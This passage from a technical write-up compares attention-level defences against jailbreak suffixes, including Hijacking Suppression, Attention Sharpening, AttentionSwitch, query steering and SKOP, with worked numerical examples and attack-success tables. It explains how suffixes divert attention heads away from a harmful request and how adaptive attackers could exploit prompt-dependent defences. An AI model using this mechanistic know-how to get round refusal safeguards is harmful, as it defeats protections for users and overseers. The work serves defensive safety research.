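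If value steering resists attacks better than query steering at the same level of over-refusal, its constant steered term is an advantage in practice. If steering both values and queries works even better, moving attention back towards the request probably helps, and the recorded attention weights could confirm this. But steering both could also do worse, perhaps only under adaptive attack, when the attacker can search for text whose keys make the query steering help the attack.

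## Defences that act on attention itself

Value-only steering can't restore evidence of harm that attention heads have failed to copy. Other methods change the attention weights or scale the output of whole heads, and some of them greatly reduce attack success. But a defence can lower attack success without moving any attention back to the harmful request, and several of these methods would weaken a steering vector added to the values.

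The earlier threshold example shows how they differ. A suffix with a value of −1 receives 90% of a head's attention, and a request with a value of 4 receives 5%. The head therefore outputs −0.70, well below the 1.5 needed for refusal.

### Shrinking the strongest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues based a defence called Hijacking Suppression on their finding that suffixes act through the template tokens. It has three steps:

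1. List what each token of the user's message contributes to each template token, in every head and layer.
2. Pick the 1% of these contributions with the highest attention weights.
3. Multiply each of them by 0.1.

For example, in a model with 26 layers of 8 heads each, a 40-token message and 5 template tokens give 41,600 contributions, and the method shrinks 416 of them. It needs no training, and the operator doesn't have to know where a suffix begins.

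The test used about 1,500 prompts with adversarial suffixes. AlpacaEval measures the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

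The starting rate is the same for all three models, so it probably reflects how the researchers assembled the prompts more than how vulnerable each model is.

Hijacking Suppression weakens the suffix's contribution without giving its attention to other tokens. In the example, that contribution shrinks from −0.90 to −0.09, so the head's output is 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11. The request still gets only 5% of the attention. In the knockout test described earlier, by contrast, softmax redistributed the suffix's attention to the remaining tokens. Here that would raise the request's share to 50% and the head's output to 2.0, which is enough for refusal.

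If the suffix's content were worth 0, suppression wouldn't change this head's output. The large drop in attack success therefore suggests that suffixes work partly by adding content that opposes refusal, and not only by taking attention from the request. The drop could also have other causes. Changing the template tokens in one layer changes their queries in the next, so later heads may attend more to the request. Gemma 2 also normalises each attention layer's output, so shrinking the suffix's contribution makes the request's contribution larger.

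The method could also weaken refusal when a harmful request comes without a suffix. The request is then the only text in the user's message, so the strongest 1% of contributions, which the method shrinks, all come from it. A test on suffix prompts can't show how often this weakens refusal. The test was also static, since the suffixes came from attacks on the undefended models.

### Sharpening the attention weights

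Attention Sharpening, the defence that Hu and colleagues propose, divides the attention scores by a temperature T below 1 before applying softmax. It does this for the prompt tokens each time the model produces a token of its reply:

new aᵢ = A × exp(sᵢ/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sₙ/T))

A is the total attention the prompt would have received anyway, so only its split among the prompt tokens changes. Dividing by T raises the ratio between any two attention weights to the power 1/T. At T = 0.4, a token with twice another's attention ends up with 2^2.5 (about 5.7) times as much.

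Sharpening therefore favours whichever token already receives the most attention. In the example, the suffix receives 18 times as much attention as the request. If each is treated as one token, sharpening at T = 0.4 increases that ratio to about 1,375, and the head's output falls from −0.70 to −1.00. Sharpening helps the request only in heads where the request still receives more attention than the suffix.

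Hu and colleagues expect sharpening to reduce attack success in both kinds of head. If attention gathers on the request, the model is more likely to detect the harm. If it gathers on the jailbreak text, too little may remain on the request for the model to produce a relevant harmful answer. Their classifier looks for harmful answers, so it doesn't distinguish this second outcome from a refusal.

They tested sharpening on four kinds of jailbreak prompt, keeping only prompts that had succeeded against the undefended model, so the attack success rate started at 100%. The last column gives the percentage of answers to ordinary instructions that a judge preferred to a reference model's answers.

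| Model | Attack success with sharpening (%) | Answers preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75 | 79.5 → 78.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53 | 79.1 → 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 86.8 → 84.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 87.1 → 84.4 |

These figures probably overstate the benefit a little. The models' output was partly random, so some of the prompts would have failed on a second try even without a defence.

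Hu and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, optimising suffixes against the sharpened models. Average attack success was 42% without sharpening, 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. Sharpening helped most in the models that were easiest to attack: at T = 0.2, the rate fell from 63% to 11% in Qwen but only from 11% to 9% in Llama. Lower temperatures also made ordinary answers worse.

Hu and colleagues found better evidence of restored attention for two older defences. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses, while Token Highlighter weakens the tokens that do most to make the model comply. As Hu and colleagues increased the strength of either defence, heads gave more of their attention to the request and fewer attacks succeeded. This doesn't show that the restored attention caused the improvement, because both defences also damage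 the content of the jailbreak text.

### Turning whole heads up or down

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave a head's attention weights alone and multiply its whole output by a factor α. Their method, which dates from November 2026, calculates the factor from the head's query at the current token:

α = exp(ln 5 × tanh(q · w / √d + b))

Here q is the normalised query, and w and b are learned separately for each head. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, α always lies between 0.2 and 5. When the expression inside tanh is 0, α is 1 and the head works as usual. At 0.5, α is about 2.1 and the head's output roughly doubles.

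The method scales 20% of the heads and learns which ones to scale as it learns the factors. Training has three stages:

1. Learn scaling factors for all heads.
2. Give each head a selection score. At each step, add random noise to the scores, scale only the top 20% of heads, and adjust both the scores and the factors. The noise gives lower-ranked heads a chance to prove useful.
3. Drop the noise, fix the top 20% and refine their factors.

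A head is either in the top 20% or not, so this selection provides no gradient for training. When updating the scores, the method therefore replaces the selection with a softmax, which changes smoothly.

Obidov and colleagues trained with as few as 15 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 15 harmless prompts paired with the model's own answers. The table gives results for that amount of data, as percentages without and with AttentionSwitch. The static tests cover plain harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak, and XSTest again measures over-refusal.

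| Model | Static tests | Adaptive suffixes | Adaptive rewriting | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5 → 0.4 | 9.4 → 1.7 | 28.5 → 21.7 | 7.6 → 13.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 38.3 → 7.9 | 41.7 → 28.5 | 62.1 → 27.7 | 18.0 → 17.6 |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 56.8 → 8.4 | 64.7 → 12.3 | 69.8 → 24.7 | 4.0 → 4.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.2 → 0.2 | 28.1 → 9.8 | 52.8 → 7.7 | 10.8 → 10.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.2 → 0.1 | 8.5 → 3.0 | 42.1 → 10.6 | 2.8 → 4.4 |

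Across the five models, the average share of ordinary harmless requests that received a helpful answer fell only from 99.1% to 97.7%, and MMLU scores barely changed.

AttentionSwitch did worse against adaptive attacks, with an average attack success rate of 14.8% compared with 3.4% in the static tests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the harmful training prompts included jailbreaks for the static tests but were all plain requests for the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks were therefore unlike anything the method had trained on.

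Scaling a head can't restore its attention to the request. It multiplies the contributions of the request and the suffix by the same factor, so the suffix still outweighs the request. In the example, a factor of 0.2 reduces the head's push towards compliance from −0.70 to −0.14, but no positive factor can turn it into evidence of harm.

AttentionSwitch can change the balance between heads. Since jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal in some heads and strengthen it in others, a defence could turn the first group down and the second up. Obidov and colleagues don't show that their method does this, but their ablations show that the factors need to depend on the prompt. Replacing them with fixed factors raised average attack success from 3.4% to 17.1%. Choosing the heads first and learning the factors afterwards raised it only to 7.4%.

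This dependence on the prompt also gives an attacker some influence over the defence, much as with conditional steering. A suffix can change the queries at the template tokens, which changes the scaling factors there, but it can't affect the factors at the request's own tokens because they come before it. AttentionSwitch scales heads throughout the prompt, so it can strengthen the evidence stored at the request before the suffix has any effect. Later heads still have to attend to the request to use that evidence.

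### Steering where a head attends

Query steering, unlike value steering, acts on a head only by moving its attention. Adding a vector r to the query with strength λ changes the attention score of token j to:

(q + λr) · kⱼ / √d = sⱼ + λ(r · kⱼ) / √d

The second term is the entire direct effect on the head, and it matters only if the vector matches some keys better than others.

Luo and colleagues removed the main directions along which keys differ. Steering then lost most of its effect on truthfulness, but the model recovered much of the reasoning ability that steering had damaged. By contrast, when Cheng and colleagues froze attention, refusal steering in the residual stream kept most of its effect.

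Query steering can counter the attack by moving the head's attention towards the request. Suppose it adds 2 to the request's score and nothing to the others. The request's share of attention then rises from 5% to 28%, the suffix's falls from 90% to 68%, and the head's output rises from −0.70 to 0.44. But if the suffix's key matches the steering vector equally well, its score also rises by 2. The gap between the two scores then doesn't change, and the output stays at about −0.7.

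Query steering could cause over-refusal too. In the harmless question about how to kill a Python process, suppose "kill" has a value of 4 and gets 12.5% of a head's attention. The head writes 0.5, well below the refusal threshold. If steering raises the score of "kill" by 2, it gets 51% of the attention and the head writes 2.05, so the model refuses. Whether this happens depends on how closely the word's key resembles the keys of harmful requests.

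### Limiting the damage from query steering

Luo and colleagues' own method, SKOP, dates from May 2026 and is meant to stop query steering from damaging a model's other abilities, not to defend against jailbreaks. In one test, they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking and gave it school maths problems. In 11% of the steered model's answers, the text wrongly stated that necessary information was missing. One such answer stated that the problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

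SKOP first runs the unsteered model on ordinary text and divides the tokens that each head can attend to into two groups. The focus tokens are the smallest set that together receive 80% of the attention, and all the others are tail tokens. A steering vector changes the gap in score between a focus token a and a tail token b by:

λ r · (kₐ − k_b) / √d

SKOP collects many of these key differences, finds the few directions that account for 90% of their total squared size, and removes those directions from r. For example, if the keys of focus and tail tokens differ only in their first entry and r is (1, 3), SKOP changes r to (0, 3). The new vector no longer moves attention between the two groups but can still move it among the focus tokens. SKOP makes this correction only in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb the gaps most, and leaves the vector unchanged in the others.

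The next table shows the effect of each part of the vector when Luo and colleagues steer only those heads in Llama 3.1 8B. General ability is the average score on tests of common sense and school maths. The last column shows how often the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of a head's attention.

| Part of the vector used | Truthful and informative answers (%) | General ability (%) | Large loss of focus (%) |
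|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8 |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4 |

The part that SKOP keeps provides 88% of the gain in truthfulness and causes about a fifth of the damage. Luo and colleagues think this part works mainly by moving attention among the focus tokens, but they haven't tested this directly.

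When every head was steered, SKOP kept more than 95% of the effect of ordinary query steering. Luo and colleagues say it cut the loss of general ability by a factor of 5 to 7. A simple average of their four ability tests gives a factor of about 8 in Llama, where the average fell from 59.6 to 26.6 with ordinary query steering and to 55.5 with SKOP. The factor is about 4.6 in Gemma 2 9B.

SKOP might be counterproductive against a jailbreak. It is designed to keep attention on the tokens that a head already attends to most, and under attack those tokens may belong to the suffix. The request would then be among the tail tokens, and SKOP suppresses shifts of attention towards those. How much this matters depends on whether the keys of requests and suffixes differ along the directions that SKOP removes, which it learns from ordinary text. The tests covered truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking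 and corrigibility, but not refusal or jailbreaks.

### Combining these methods with value steering

Suppose the operator also adds 1.4 units of refusal to every token's value, which is slightly too little to make the model refuse a harmless prompt that scores 0. The table shows the results for the attacked head if AttentionSwitch turns the head down to 0.2 and query steering adds 2 to the request's score.

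| Defence | Evidence of harm | Value steering that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Hijacking Suppression | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Attention Sharpening, T = 0.4 | −1.00 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| AttentionSwitch | −0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Query steering | 0.44 | 1.40 | 1.84 |

Only query steering raises the total above 1.5, because it recovers evidence from the request and leaves the steering signal intact. Neither query steering nor value steering would be enough on its own.

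Hijacking Suppression interferes with value steering because it shrinks everything the suffix contributes, including the steering vector it carries. The effective attention weights then sum to 0.19 instead of 1. AttentionSwitch scales the steering vector along with everything else the head writes. An operator could avoid both problems by adding the vector after the defence acts. The totals would then be 1.51 and 1.26, so Hijacking Suppression would just succeed. The example understates the effect of AttentionSwitch, though, because it leaves out the other heads that the method could amplify.

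Sharpening preserves a vector added directly to the values, but it could severely weaken steering in the residual stream. The earlier head puts 60% of its attention on a sink 100 times the size of other tokens. If it spreads the rest evenly over 40 tokens, sharpening at T = 0.4 raises the sink's share to 99.9% and reduces the steered term from about 0.41 of full strength to about 0.01.

Torop and colleagues tested steering queries and values together on the same four behaviours, without jailbreaks. When they promoted each behaviour in two models, the combination beat the better single method in six of eight comparisons. For corrigibility in LLaMA 3.1 8B, the score was 3.29 with queries alone, 2.93 with values alone and 3.49 with both. In the other two comparisons, the combination did worse than value steering alone. In LLaMA, for example, the share of truthful and informative answers fell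 from 83.1% to 80.7%.

The two kinds of steering also need separate strengths. Torop and colleagues could make query steering 3 to 8 times as strong as value steering before the text broke down. To combine the two, they found the best strength for each alone and then raised both in a fixed ratio, so a wider search might have found better combinations.

Steering queries and values together can badly damage a model's other abilities. Luo and colleagues did this by steering the normalised input to attention. At the strengths that best promoted each behaviour, it lowered Llama's average on the four ability tests from 59.6 to 16.9, even further than query steering alone did. An operator could instead use SKOP's corrected query vector with a separate value vector, which might avoid much of the damage from moving attention.
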